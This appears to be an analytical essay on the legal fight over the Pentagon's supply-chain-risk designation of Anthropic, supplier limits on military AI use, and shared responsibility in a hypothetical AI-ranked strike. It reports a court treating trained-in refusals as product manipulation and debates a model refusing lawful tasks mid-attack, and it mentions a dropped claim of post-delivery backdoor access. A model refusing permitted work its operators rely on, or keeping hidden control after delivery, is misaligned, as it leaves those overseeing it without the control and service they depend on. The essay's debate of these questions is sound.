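In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a statute about sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models after delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she also made her earlier temporary injunction permanent.

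The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fell within that wording. It did not need to find a bad motive, and said it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because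 she thought the statute covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

Judge Lin attributed the Pentagon's measures to Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority attributed the ban to the contract dispute. But their technical points could both be true. Lin found that Anthropic could not change a model after delivery, and the majority was concerned that the company could train refusals into the next version.

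For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but this ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that potentially covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

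*"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's account of the final negotiations includes no such limits, though Michael may have meant earlier or commercial terms. The difference matters for decision support. Neither of the two remaining limits, as the court describes them, would stop a commander from asking Claude to rank courses of action, because a person would still decide.

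### Whether a supplier may restrict lawful military use

One argument for letting a company refuse to sell its model for some military uses is that a company that has watched its model fail in testing knows things about it that a customer does not. A requirement that use be lawful sets no minimum reliability for software. A supplier that expects its product to kill the wrong people has a moral reason not to sell it for that purpose. The government can buy from another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

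The case against letting suppliers set limits on military use is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. If the suppliers of maps, radios and language models each added their own limits, military staff might have to check a dozen contracts before acting. The limits could also be hardest to apply when time is shortest. Golden Dome's software might advise people in peacetime and fire automatically in a mass attack. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" probably does not include shooting down a missile with nobody aboard, but a crew with 100 seconds cannot stop to settle the question, and if the model refused at that moment, a city could be destroyed.

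If a supplier states its limits and its model's built-in refusals before the sale, the military can test for them, plan around them or buy from another supplier. A restriction that first appears during an attack is far more dangerous than one disclosed in advance. This is a reason to let suppliers refuse certain uses in the contract but give them no control over a system once it is in service. This arrangement would work badly if only one company had an adequate model, because its refusal would then amount to a veto.

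The Pentagon also seems to accept some limits. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The contracts may contain qualifications that the company's description leaves out. If the description is accurate, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about wording or trust.

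A supplier that gives up its restrictions on use still has a duty to warn. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Amodei's emails about Claude's unreliability would have served as a warning to the Pentagon and might also have helped protect the company under *Boyle*.

### A strike approved in 40 seconds

In a hypothetical case, an intercepted message suggests that a missile launcher will move in 15 minutes. The software matches the message to a farm building that an analyst identified as a launcher site 19 days ago. Since then, the launcher has left and two displaced families have moved in. A drone could inspect the building in nine minutes.

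The software scores an immediate strike at 90 for speed and 50 for certainty about the target. Waiting for the drone scores 40 and 95. The default weights, 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for certainty, put the immediate strike first by 74 points to 62. Waiting would have come first with any weight on speed below about 0.47. The duty officer sees the totals but not the weights. The brigade commander's standing rule lets duty officers approve any top-ranked strike if the software predicts fewer than five civilian deaths. The officer approves the strike after 40 seconds, and it kills nine people.

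| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it should have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The weight favours speed, and old data do not lower the certainty score | The default and the display | Whether rankings stay sound when data are old |
| Intelligence office | The image was 19 days old | The entry, or a warning attached to it | Whether the site was still in use |
| Buyer and testers | The trials used only fresh data | The contract and the trials | Performance with realistic data |
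| Commander | Officers usually took the top-ranked plan | The terms of the rule | Whether the rule left room to verify targets |
| Duty officer | The ranking, and when the drone could arrive | Whether to strike or wait | The target, as far as time allowed |

The officer deserves some blame, because waiting nine minutes was feasible. The commander probably deserves more, because the rule replaced verification with a ranking and the commander had weeks to notice that. The state is probably responsible for failing to take feasible precautions. But nobody meant to hit civilians or knew they were there, so a war-crimes conviction is unlikely, and an American court would probably dismiss a claim against the designer. Nine people could therefore die through several people's carelessness without anyone going to prison or paying damages.

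Now suppose the launcher was going to fire on a city within 60 seconds. The officer could not have waited for the drone, and 40 seconds would have been most of the time available. The officer would deserve little or no blame, and the strike might even be lawful. The intelligence office's old entry would matter much more, because nobody later in the process would have had time to catch it.

If the screen had displayed "19 days old" in large type beside the ranking, some of the blame would shift from the designer to the officer. If the ministry had bought the software after the designer warned it in writing that the ranking ignored the age of the data, most of the designer's responsibility would shift to the ministry.

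If the commander had read a report a week earlier about two strikes on empty buildings, both caused by old entries, keeping the rule unchanged would be reckless. If the officer had seen children on a live video feed and approved the strike anyway, that could be a war crime. A commander who left this officer on duty, knowing that he ignored such feeds, could then face command responsibility, even though the software would be the same.

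### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Updating the entry, lowering the weight, narrowing the rule or waiting for the drone would each probably have saved the nine people. Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% therefore makes little sense. Two people who each had the power and the duty to prevent a death can both be fully responsible for it.

One objection to dividing responsibility among designers, commanders and institutions is that in practice each will blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Sharing responsibility can also make checks less effective. If five offices each independently catch half of all errors, only about 3% get through. But if each office relaxes because four others are also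 checking, and catches just 10%, about 59% get through. Only 50% would get past a single office that knew it was the only check and caught half of the errors.

One remedy is to name one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose and Senator Schiff's bill would partly do. Nobody could then claim the decision was someone else's. But if that person cannot see the weights, question the data or refuse to use the system, the law will make them a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

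Another approach is to name a different person for each duty before the system enters service. One would sign for the age of the data, another for the weights and defaults, another for the tests, and the commander for the rule. Military aviation already does something similar, with a mechanic signing for a repair and a pilot signing to accept the aircraft. But failures often come from a combination of factors. In the invented case, the old image might have done no harm if the weight on speed had been lower, and neither signatory would have checked both. Somebody would also have to sign for the whole arrangement, and the integrators are the obvious candidates.

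In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for certain harms from autonomous weapons, which she calls "war torts", whether or not any individual is guilty. Extending this liability to AI advice would compensate the families in the farm building without a long argument about who had been careless. But a rich state might come to treat the payments as a running cost, and the money would come from taxpayers rather than from the people who set the weight and wrote the rule. The payments would do more good if each one also triggered a published inquiry into which of the named people had failed to do what they signed for.
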